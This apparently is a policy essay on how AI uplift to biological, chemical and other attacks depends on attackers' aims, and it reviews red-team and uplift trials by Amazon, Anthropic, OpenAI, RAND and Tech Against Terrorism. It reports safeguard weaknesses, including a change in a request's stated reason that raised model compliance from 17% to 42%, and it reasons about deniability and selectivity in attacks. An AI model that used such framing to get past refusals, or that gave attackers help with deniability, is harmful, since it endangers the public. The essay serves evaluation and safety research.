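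The researchers hope to extend the method to biological weapons, where they suggest that the lack of recent attacks can at least set an upper limit on today's risk. That limit applies to the product of the factors, not to each factor separately. As with low death tolls, the same record could come from many attackers who almost always fail or from a few who would usually succeed. An AI model that made success easier would add far more risk in the first case.

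## How does the attacker's aim change the risk an AI model adds?

Righetti has built a model similar to SaferAI's for one biological scenario. In it, a lone attacker, or a group of up to five that no larger organization directs, engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model counts only people who would try to cause an epidemic, so it gives an idea of how much risk AI adds through maximizing attackers and how much that estimate depends on how many of them there are.

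### A model of lone attackers

The model multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called science graduates here), and everyone else. Where AI changes an estimate, the table gives the figures before and after:

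| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: chance of making a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: chance of also overcoming practical obstacles, such as the police | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
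| E: chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The summary tables in Righetti's report label O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". This seems to be a mistake, because the body of the report gives 65%, 26% and 26% as success rates. A rough calculation also supports reading O as a success rate. Multiplying A, L and O then gives about 124,000 people who could carry out such an attack without AI's help, which is fairly close to the published 89,000. Reading O as a failure rate gives over 300,000.

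The figures after the arrows assume that an AI model passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that judges chosen by the US national security community score at 7 out of 9 on average.

Righetti estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02–1.4%) to about 1% (0.15–13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). At $8.75 million per death, the extra 12,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of about $100 billion.

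The death figures are medians from a simulation, so multiplying the rows doesn't reproduce them. A 1.05% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would mean about 26,000 expected deaths a year, not 14,000. The average is higher than the median because the results extend much further above the median than below it. If they roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which Righetti often assumes for the inputs, the average is about four times the median. Someone who wants to minimize expected deaths should care about the average, so the headline figures may understate the problem.

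Six experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. For the six experts alone, the median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These estimates are weak confirmation because the reviewers had already read a draft with Righetti's reasoning.

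### How many people would try?

R is where the model accounts for what people want. Righetti counts someone as trying if they put in at least a month of serious effort, and uses four kinds of evidence to estimate how rare such people are:

- Past cases. A database lists 13 attempts to obtain biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. If half of those responsible were science graduates, that is about one attempt a year per 100 million science graduates.
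- Other rare violence, such as plots to assassinate American presidents.
- Beliefs. Righetti estimates how many people hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs, then how many of them would act violently. He treats the result as a lower bound.
- A survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, which he treats as an upper bound. Two of the answers implied that one person in a thousand would try to cause an epidemic in a given year.

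In its comparison with assassinations, the main text of Righetti's report overstates the rate of plots about thirtyfold. It gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, rounded to 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because about 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years amount to some 14 billion person-years.

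The final estimate has a similar gap. The appendix concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously pursue epidemic terrorism in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. It applies this rate to the 20 million science graduates, but the model uses 0.03 per million for them, which is 30 times higher. Each best guess lies outside the other's 90% range.

Secrecy might justify the higher number. Public records suggest about one case involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. The same could be true of epidemic weapons. Outsiders would find this hard to check, though governments may have private information that would help.

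The risk model multiplies R by everything else, so the choice matters a lot. If R were 30 times lower for all three groups, AI would add about 400 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000, and the loss would be about $3.5 billion instead of $100 billion.

Righetti also assumes that AI would make more people willing to try. He doubles R for everyone without a biology PhD, reasoning that people are more likely to attempt something if they expect to succeed. Multiplying the figures in the table shows that this assumption accounts for nearly half of the added risk. The annual probability of an epidemic reaches about 1.1% with the doubling and about 0.7% without it.

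The reviewers disagreed about this. One expected more attempts from every group, especially science graduates. Another considered raising R but decided that doing so was too speculative.

Whether R should rise depends on whether people now hold back because an attack is too difficult or because they don't want an epidemic.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This suggests that skill alone rarely leads to an attack. It is weaker evidence about the people AI would newly enable, who are far more numerous and may have different motives. The article raises the question of whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no special expertise, would use a biological weapon instead of a gun if he could, which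 nobody knows because such shooters have never had that option.

Motivation also affects how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month trying, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI model that helped only people willing to spend a year in a laboratory would therefore help few of those who start.

Ability and willingness increase the risk much more together than separately. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when the science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 when their willingness rises to one in a million. When both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

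The risk model was designed for a narrow scenario, so it doesn't cover attackers with other aims. One reviewer objected that most past bioterrorists "were not trying to kill 10,000 people." Such people don't count towards R, and the total leaves out any harm they do with AI's help.

The same limit applies to Righetti's most severe scenario, in which AI also helps attackers find deadlier viruses. The average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million, and expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. The model keeps R the same as in the previous scenario, which is reasonable for attackers who want as many deaths as possible, but a restrained attacker would be less likely to use a deadlier weapon.

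### When a more selective weapon adds more attacks than a deadlier one

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a group already has the means to carry out an attack, and the attention and pressure on the government would be worth 10 to it. The attack would kill some bystanders, and the group expects the resulting backlash among its supporters to subtract 8 from that value. It expects the arrests and retaliation that would follow from being blamed to subtract another 4. The attack's net value is 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, so the group holds back.

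An AI model could then change the attack in several ways:

| What AI does | Value | Backlash | Blame | Net value | Does the group attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 4 | −2 | No |
| Doubles the weapon's lethality | 10 | 16 | 4 | −10 | No |
| Halves the unintended deaths | 10 | 4 | 4 | +2 | Yes |
| Halves the chance that anyone identifies the group | 10 | 4 | 2 | +4 | Yes |

Making the weapon twice as lethal doubles the backlash and gives the group more reason to hold back. Halving the unintended deaths improves the attack's selectivity (how well the group can confine it to the intended targets and effects), and the group now attacks. Better deniability has an even larger effect in this example because it reduces both harms to the group. If supporters still found out and only the government didn't know who was responsible, the backlash would stay at 8 and the net value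 would be zero.

If the same group were a maximizing attacker with no supporters to lose, its backlash would be zero and the attack would already be worth 6, so only a lack of ability could stop it. A deadlier weapon would make the attack more attractive, but better selectivity would not. Al-Qaeda's leaders were closer to this position when they planned attacks on American cities than when they told their branch in Iraq to stop killing Muslims.

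The illustration assumes that extra deaths bring the restrained group no benefit. If doubling the lethality also raised the attack's value from 10 to more than 20, the group would attack. That could happen if a rival group was winning recruits by killing more people.

The added risk also depends on how close a group is to attacking. If the backlash were 30 instead of 8, halving it would still leave the attack worth −9 to the group. And some people refuse to kill on principle, so they would not weigh a bystander's death against publicity. Better selectivity adds attacks only if some groups are close to finding an attack worthwhile, and nobody has measured how many are.

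More attacks don't necessarily mean more deaths. Suppose there are ten groups, and each attack kills 20 bystanders. If six groups attack and four hold back, 120 bystanders die. If AI then halves the deaths per attack and all ten groups attack, 100 die. But if only four groups had been attacking before, deaths would rise from 80 to 100. In both cases there are more attacks, and probably more of the damage the attackers intended.

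A test of whether a model could make a weapon deadlier would therefore miss the help that would persuade this group to act.

### A hundred attackers with different aims

Restrained attackers could be easy to persuade and still matter little if maximizing attackers do most of the damage. A second illustration compares the two. Suppose there are 100 potential attackers, of whom 2 are maximizing and want to kill 10,000 people. The other 98 want to cause a disruption that would cost $200 million. AI helps both:

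| | 2 maximizing attackers | 98 other attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a successful attack | 10,000 deaths | $200 million |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% each | 5% each |
| Chance of success with AI | 1% each | 10% each |
| Added loss per attacker | $900 million | $10 million |
| Total added loss | $1.8 billion | $0.98 billion |

The calculation values each death at $10 million:

2 × 0.9% × 10,000 × $10 million = $1.8 billion

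98 × 5% × $200 million = $0.98 billion

The two maximizing attackers among the 100 account for about 65% of the added loss, even though they will probably fail. If there were about 1.1 maximizing attackers among the 100, they would add as much loss as the attackers who aim for disruption. With fewer than that, disruption would add more.

An assessor who treated all 100 attackers as maximizing would estimate an added loss of $90 billion, about 32 times the true total of $2.78 billion. If the assessor assumed they all wanted disruption, the estimate would be $1 billion, a little over a third of the true total. An assessor who correctly counted the maximizing attackers but ignored the rest would miss $0.98 billion of the total.

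These results depend heavily on the numbers. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, values a life at $1 million to $10 million. Using the lower figure, or changing the other assumptions one at a time, gives quite different answers:

| Change to the example | Added loss from the 2 maximizing attackers | Number of maximizing attackers at which the losses are equal |
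|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 billion | 1.1 |
| Each death counts as $1 million | $0.18 billion | 10 |
| AI raises the maximizing attackers' chance only to 0.2% | $0.2 billion | 9.1 |
| A successful attack kills 2.5 million people | $450 billion | 0.004 |

The last row uses Righetti's average for an epidemic. With that many deaths at stake, a 1 in 225 chance that one of the 100 attackers is maximizing would be enough to match the added loss from disruption. Such a large attack would be harder to carry out, so the chance of success should probably be lower than in the example, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower before disruption mattered more.

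The example also assumes a fixed number of attackers, which the first illustration gives a reason to doubt. If better deniability led another 50 groups to attempt a $200 million disruption, each with a 10% chance of success, they would add $1 billion to the expected loss, slightly more than AI added by helping the original 98.

### The case for planning for the worst attacker

AI developers often plan for the most dangerous attacker they can imagine. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), researchers played that attacker before the company released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking by training it further on tasks related to creating biological threats and on challenges from hacking competitions. They then compared it with other models.

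The altered model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had not made available for download. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues (2026) conclude that releasing gpt-oss would add only limited new harm.

If this approach shows that even a skilled team trying its hardest gets little extra help from a model, the developer doesn't need to know how many people want to cause an epidemic. The finding applies only to the abilities tested, but for those abilities it holds for attackers with any aim. If the team gets a lot of extra help, the developer still has to work out how likely anyone is to use the model that way.

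Three arguments support continuing to plan for the worst attacker in that case. One is that rare maximizing attackers can cause most of the expected harm. The second illustration supports this, and so does the heavy-tailed distribution of deaths from terrorism, in which a few attacks account for a large share. A developer that could protect against only one of the two kinds of attacker in the example should protect against the maximizing kind, though this would still leave $0.98 billion of added losses.

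Developers can't know what strangers want, but that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the worst. In the example, an assessor might think there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 attackers is maximizing and a 10% chance that 20 of them are. The expected number of maximizing attackers is still 2, so the expected loss is still $2.78 billion. Uncertainty raises the estimated loss only if it raises that expected number. This can easily happen with rare aims, because a best guess of one person in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it could be too low by much more.

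Treating every attacker as maximizing can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a safeguard would prevent all of the added harm but cost $10 billion by blocking useful research. A developer that estimated the harm at $90 billion would adopt it, although the true benefit is $2.78 billion. If the safeguard cost $2 billion, a developer that counted only the two maximizing attackers would reject it, because they account for $1.8 billion of the harm. A developer that counted both kinds of attacker would correctly reject the safeguard at $10 billion and adopt it at $2 billion.

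The strongest argument for caution concerns open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern them, notes that developers can't recall these models after release and that users can bypass their built-in safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add restrictions if it finds that it misjudged its users. If the losses in the example were annual, they would total $2.78 billion if the company fixed the problem after a year, and $13.9 billion if nobody could fix it for five years.

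Aims can also change after a release. Groups split, leaders die and supporters come to accept more violence. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore has to consider people who may become maximizing attackers years later, as well as those who already are. This is a good reason to demand more evidence of restraint before relying on it for an open-weight release. But disruptive attackers can keep using the model too, so developers have reason to take both kinds of harm more seriously.

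One developer's caution may achieve less if its rivals are less careful. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that within weeks of OpenAI's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If attackers can already download an equally useful model, another release adds less risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first model released with a new dangerous capability, because attackers have nothing comparable to use instead.

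The benefits of open release also count. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models capable enough to cause $100 billion to $1 trillion of expected damage a year if developers released their weights before better biological defences were in place. Both ends of that range correspond to about 100,000 deaths a year, because the essay uses a range of values for a life. According to the essay, open release probably would not bring enough economic benefit to make up for this, since it would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same model would.

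This argument is stronger than one based only on the worst possible outcome, because it compares expected damage with expected benefits. It also depends on how many people would use the model to cause an epidemic. Righetti's two estimates differ by a factor of 30. If the true number of people were lower by that factor, the damage would fall from $100 billion to about $3 billion, and a much smaller economic benefit could justify open release.

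None of the three arguments justifies ignoring attackers who want something other than mass death. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work concentrates too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, terrorist groups and more likely attacks. They welcome companies' work on pandemics, but argue that tests for pandemic viruses are a poor substitute for tests of other threats, because making a chemical weapon or a bomb involves different technical steps.

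Hersman and Nelson also suggest that covering lesser attacks could help prevent the worst ones, since someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. That is possible, but Aum Shinrikyo moved in the opposite direction, turning to sarin after its biological weapons failed. The case for covering both kinds of attacker holds even if the lesser attackers never try anything worse. In the second illustration, a safeguard that stopped only the maximizing attackers would not stop the 98 others.

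## What should capability evaluations measure if attackers hold back?

A developer can guard against both kinds of attacker only if its tests detect the help that each would want. Most published tests measure help with mass killing. In one of the largest, Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model in all four CBRN categories (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, July 2026).

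### How the Amazon study measured uplift

The researchers wanted people who knew a little science but weren't experts. They invited more than 7,000 people, vetted the 2,000 or so who registered, and ended up with 527 "red teams", each of them one person who wrote a plan for an attack. In each weapon category, they divided the participants into three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
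|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Write a plan using ordinary internet search | Revise it with the model |
| Control | Write a plan using ordinary internet search | Does not take part |
| Model from the start | Write a plan with the model | Does not take part |

This arrangement separates two kinds of help. The researchers measure generative uplift, which is how much the model helps someone start from nothing, by comparing the third group's plans with all the first-day plans made without the model. They measure revisionist uplift, which is how much the model improves an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's two versions.

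Facilitators then removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me", and experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Technical experts judged whether each step was accurate, complete and likely to work. Operational experts, who knew about terrorism or policing, judged whether security forces would stop the plot and whether the attacker could manage the non-scientific parts. At least two experts of each kind scored every plan, and another joined if they disagreed widely.

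An improvement in any of these scores counted as material uplift if it was statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and equal to at least 10% of the score's range (ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%). Both criteria applied to generative and to revisionist uplift.

Only the radiological category showed material uplift. For that category, the paper mentions only generative uplift, so it isn't clear that the result met the rule as written. Amazon still added training data aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified and updated its content filters. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds, though the paper doesn't give the new scores.

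Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of experts as 67 but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78. The difference of 11 is the number of nuclear experts. The paper mentions that the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, so the longer list probably counts them twice. The group sizes also add up to 531 participants instead of 527.

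### What the participants could not decide

In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, every participant played a lone "incel" (involuntary celibate) with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a large public event. A one-page profile described his life, radicalization and motives. The researchers also chose the harmful agent and the target.

The researchers say an attack begins with choosing a category of weapon, an agent and a target, but they made all three choices for the participants. The study therefore can't show whether the model would have led someone to choose differently or give up. This could hide uplift for maximizing attackers as well as restrained ones. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, experts rated it very strong at selecting scenarios, which doesn't help someone who already has a scenario.

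The researchers recognized that motives affect the choice of weapon. They judged an incel unlikely to pursue nuclear weapons, so their nuclear scenario instead had a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000, who had to obtain nuclear material and move it across a border. But they changed the attacker, the budget and the task together, so the results can't show what difference the motive made.

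The goal of 100 casualties is also a minimum, and casualties need not be deaths. In the biological scenario, the goal was 100 serious infections. A plan that would injure 100 people and one that would kill 10,000 could both meet this kind of goal. The 1984 salad-bar poisonings in Oregon, which made 751 people ill, might have met it too, depending on what counts as serious, even though the attackers only wanted to keep people from voting in an election.

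The plans left out messages after an attack and warnings before it, where restraint would be easiest to see. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a plan could include these stages and recommend that other researchers state which stages they cover.

Differences in aims may also have distorted the study's comparison with real attacks. The researchers checked the experts' estimates against a database of CBRN incidents. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 (55%) led to someone using a chemical, and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. The technical experts gave the model-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of each outcome. By these estimates, the participants were much less likely than real plotters to use a chemical but almost four times as likely to cause mass casualties.

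The experts may simply have overestimated casualties. But every participant was aiming for at least 100, while some of the real plotters may have wanted only to poison one person or cause a scare. If only a quarter of the plotters wanted 100 casualties, the 11 who succeeded would be about 11% of those who tried, and the participants' plans would be no better than the historical record. The database figures also exclude people who apparently got a weapon only to threaten others, although this makes sense for estimating how often attempted releases succeed.

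Two features of the study would still work for assessing an attacker with other aims. The experts scored the chance of delivering the weapon separately from the chance of mass casualties, and delivery alone may be enough for someone who wants to empty a building. Their instructions also give "casualties or disruption" as examples of intended consequences, so a scenario with a disruptive goal would fit the existing scoring form with few changes.

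### What other tests assume

When Anthropic published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it acknowledged that threat actors "vary widely in resources, expertise, and intent". But its expert red teams explored only biological events with a much greater impact than COVID-19 and chemical attacks with more than 3,000 casualties. The median expert thought the model would save meaningful time.

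Anthropic also ran two trials with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons experience. In one, 12 biologists used the model to write a laboratory protocol for a virus. Out of a possible 18 errors serious enough to ruin the procedure, they made an average of 4.3, significantly fewer than six people who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. In the other, ten biologists wrote plans for a catastrophe, and the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

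Laboratory trials measure skills, so they don't need an imagined attacker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out basic tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI helped novices much more on the computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where they had up to 13 hours and outscored experts on several tests.

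Cyber evaluations have changed quickly. In the trial for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to study lower-skilled attackers, who could be teenagers showing off or saboteurs working for a foreign state. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. They also found that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

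The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested models on a wider range of attacks, sending almost 2,500 single requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Nobody carried out the same tasks without a model, so the results don't measure uplift as a randomized trial would.

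The test varied the reason given for a request but didn't compare attackers with different aims. After one change to the stated reason, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. A model's safeguards may therefore treat two attackers differently because of what they say they want, and a study in which everyone plays the same attacker can't detect that.

### Giving different groups different aims

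Some changes to these tests already have advocates. Others are inferences from the gaps in the Amazon study and the evidence on restraint:

| Change | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| Give randomly chosen groups attackers with different aims | Inference |
| Score disruption, selectivity and deniability | Inference, building on the Amazon study's separate score for delivery |
| Let participants choose a method or decline to attack | Inference |
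| Test help with conventional attacks | Breaking Defense (Brobst's article), Hersman and Nelson, and Tech Against Terrorism |
| Score cyberattacks by disruption, selectivity and deniability | Inference, building on existing trials of cyber skills |

To test the effect of aims, researchers could give every participant the same budget, time and target, and randomly assign the attacker's profile. One attacker might want as many deaths as possible. Another might belong to a movement that depends on people living near the target. Half of the participants with each profile would use the model and half would have only the internet. The result of interest is how much the uplift differs:

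Difference in uplift = (score with model − score without, for the first aim) − (score with model − score without, for the second aim)

If this difference were close to zero for every score, developers could use one scenario in place of the others. If it were large, they could learn little about the restrained attacker from a safe result for the maximizing one.

Measuring how uplift differs between two aims takes four times as many people as measuring one uplift with the same precision. With n people in each group and scores that have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ√(2/n) for one uplift estimate and σ√(4/n) for the difference between two. Matching the precision of a single estimate therefore requires twice as many people in each group, and there are four groups instead of two. The Amazon study had about 45 people in each group, so a comparison of two groups used about 90.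 A comparison of two aims would need about 360, two-thirds of the people in the whole Amazon study, for a single weapon category.

Participants might work harder on the restrained attacker's plan simply because his profile is longer or more sympathetic, which would distort the comparison. Researchers could write several profiles for each aim and check that the result doesn't depend on one character. They should also score every plan on every outcome, whatever its author was trying to achieve, because otherwise the groups would have different definitions of success.

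### Scoring more than casualties

The Amazon study's test can miss help that matters to a restrained attacker, or even count it as a failure. Suppose a model improves a plan to shut down a service, with these invented scores:

| Chance, according to the experts | Without the model | With the model | In the Amazon study's scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker delivers the weapon | 30% | 32% | Yes |
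| At least 100 people become casualties | 20% | 5% | Yes |
| The service stops for a week | 25% | 45% | No |
| The attack kills a bystander | 60% | 20% | No |
| Investigators identify the attacker | 70% | 50% | No |

The model provides no material uplift on the two existing scores, because delivery improves by only two points and mass casualties become less likely. Yet with the model's help, the attacker causes more disruption, kills fewer bystanders and is more likely to escape blame. As in an earlier example, changes like the last two can lead a group to carry out an attack it would otherwise reject.

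The new scores for selectivity and deniability need careful definitions. Selectivity could be the share of expected harm that falls on the intended targets. But an attacker could raise that share by hurting more of the intended targets without reducing harm to anyone else, so experts should also estimate the number of unintended casualties. For deniability, they could estimate the chance that investigators confidently identify the person or group responsible. The closest measure in the Amazon study is the chance that security forces stop the plot, but a saboteur can complete an attack and still be identified.

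Experts may not agree on these new scores. They already disagree on existing ones. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave them 19.6%. Judging who would be blamed for an imaginary attack could be even harder. Researchers should first try the new scores on a few plans and drop any on which experts can't roughly agree.

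More scores also mean more chances of a false alarm, so the statistical correction has to become stricter. The Amazon study used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, the limit for each is 0.17%. Adding three more comparisons would lower it only slightly, to 0.15%.

A score alone doesn't show how the model helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that future studies focus more on the mechanisms of uplift than on statistical significance. For a restrained attacker, researchers could record whether the model suggested a less harmful method, made the weapon more predictable or wrote a clearer warning. A developer might want to block help with the method and the weapon but allow help with the warning, since a clearer one could save lives if the attack went ahead anyway.

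### Letting participants choose or decline

An evaluation that requires every participant to submit an attack plan doesn't measure how likely people are to attempt an attack. Researchers could instead give participants an attacker's aims and resources and let them choose any method, or choose not to attack. The model might then affect both whether participants go ahead and how good their plans are.

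The analysis has to include the people who decide against an attack. Suppose 100 people work without the model. Half decide against an attack, and the other half write plans that each have a 10% chance of success. If all 50 plans were carried out, 5 attacks would succeed on average. Another 100 people work with the model, and only 20 decide against an attack. If the other 80 carried out plans with the same 10% chance of success, 8 attacks would succeed on average. Experts who compared only the submitted plans would find no uplift, although the expected number of successful attacks had risen by 60%.

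This change would make the results harder to interpret. If 45 people could choose among five methods, only nine might choose each one, too few for a useful comparison of the plans. People who chose a biological attack with the model might also differ from those who chose one without it, so a fair comparison would have to include everyone in both groups.

It's also the proposal most vulnerable to doubts about role-play. A student who declines an imaginary attack loses nothing, and one who picks an exotic weapon may just find it interesting. The share who decline would therefore be almost useless as an estimate of how many real attackers hold back. A difference between the groups with and without the model would be better evidence, since students were assigned to them at random. But it would only show that the model can influence such choices, not how much it would influence a real attacker's.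 Researchers could try this in a small trial before adding it to a large one.

### Adding conventional and cyber attacks

In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst proposes that AI companies treat conventional threats as about as important as CBRN threats. He wants them to hire experts in terrorism and conventional weapons, review risks by probability as well as magnitude, and work with law enforcement to identify suspicious accounts. He also wants them to strengthen safeguards on conventional weapons, especially against translating manuals and designing replacement parts.

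Brobst's proposed risk review would be a better guide than his call to treat conventional and CBRN attacks as similarly important. A company that estimated the expected harm from each might find that conventional attacks deserved half as much attention as CBRN attacks, or twice as much. It would need evidence about both, which is a good reason to start testing now whether models can help with conventional attacks.

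These tests particularly need a control group. People have long carried out shootings and bombings without AI, so a model's answer can be dangerous and still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Safeguards would also hinder bomb-disposal teams and journalists who need to translate weapons manuals.

The Amazon study supports Hersman and Nelson's call for separate tests for different weapons, since the same model gave material uplift in only one of four categories. Hersman and Nelson also want companies and governments to share information, because governments have intelligence on attackers that companies lack, and companies know more about their models and suspicious users. Government intelligence could help researchers base attacker profiles on real groups.

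Cyberattacks are the best place to try the new scores. Nobody can safely carry out a CBRN plan to see whether the experts were right, and Gupta and colleagues name this as their study's most fundamental limitation. But researchers can run a cyberattack on an isolated copy of a company's network. Instead of relying on experts' guesses, they could then measure how long the imitation service stayed down, how many computers outside the target stopped working and whether a separate team of investigators could identify the attacker.

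A simulated network would still leave out some of the harm, such as patients waiting for blood test results or suppliers going out of business, so someone would have to estimate how an outage would affect people. Investigators of real attacks can also use informers, payment records and intelligence that a simulation lacks, so the test would measure technical deniability better than the chance of escaping blame altogether.

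### Motives, costs and secrecy

A volunteer given a one-page profile can't reproduce years of hatred, fear of prison or loyalty to a movement. This limitation also applies to the Amazon study, whose participants were pretending to be radicalized. It matters less for a test of how well a model helps with an assigned aim. Participants who understand the instruction can write a plan that spares an attacker's neighbours without feeling his loyalty to them.

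Researchers can test whether the attacker profiles changed the plans by removing any direct statement of the aim from each plan and asking experts to guess it. With three equally common aims, random guesses would be right a third of the time. If the experts did no better, either the profiles had made no difference or the experts couldn't see it, and the comparison would be useless.

AI simulations may help researchers write instructions for testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses simulations to study how such instructions affect results, but warns that simulations can't replace research with people. Researchers could use them to find confusing profiles cheaply before recruiting anyone, but not to estimate how an attacker would behave.

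The objection about workload is more serious. Judging by its group sizes, the Amazon study produced about 700 plans, including the revised ones. Four to six experts scored each plan, for a total of roughly 2,800 to 4,300 assessments. Tripling the number of aims in every category would triple that total. The 360-person comparison of two aims in one category would need about half as many assessments as the Amazon study did.

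METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of its laboratory trial with Active Site at $1.9 million. METR considers talent a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, so testing another model on the same participants would have been fairly cheap. But the trial addressed only one threat, and METR expects many others to need new and harder designs.

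Adapting the study to a new attacker aim would probably take more work than testing a new model but less than studying a new threat. The researchers could keep the recruitment, the software and most of the scoring, but they would need new profiles and more participants. An easier first step would be for experts to rescore the existing Amazon plans for disruption, selectivity and deniability. Nobody wrote those plans with such goals in mind, so the new scores would show only whether the model improved these qualities as a side effect.

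Large trials also take too long to run before every release. Four leading models came out while METR and Active Site were running theirs. METR suggests in-depth trials about twice a year, used to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Different trials could cover different aims. METR warns that this schedule suits only releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

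Publishing the results could also help attackers by showing them which model to use and for what. A finding that a model is good at avoiding blame might interest someone now deterred by the fear of being caught. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports its overall finding but withholds the raw attack outputs. Amazon added its safeguards before the model's wider release, so the published scores describe a version the public can't use.

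Tech Against Terrorism publicly named the kinds of weapons for which models were least likely to refuse help. This pressures developers to fix the problem, but it also helps attackers choose what to try. Researchers could give such details to developers first and publish them after the fix. If there is no fix, as with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, researchers could publish the methods and the overall result but give the details only to people who can use them to prevent attacks.

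## How should uplift thresholds change?

A test that detected help with disruption would change little by itself, because developers add safeguards only when a result crosses an uplift threshold they have already set. Many frameworks and laws also have a harm threshold, the minimum damage an attack must be able to do before they cover it. A model that helps restrained attackers could stay below both thresholds.

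### Thresholds in December 2026

OpenAI has two harm thresholds, one much lower than the other. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU rules, uses more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

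Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the older document, so it may not last. Two weeks later the company was still using it to classify a new model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

The lower figures come from California's law, SB 53. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's version mentions deaths but not serious injuries, though it gives the figures as examples of severe harm rather than a complete definition.

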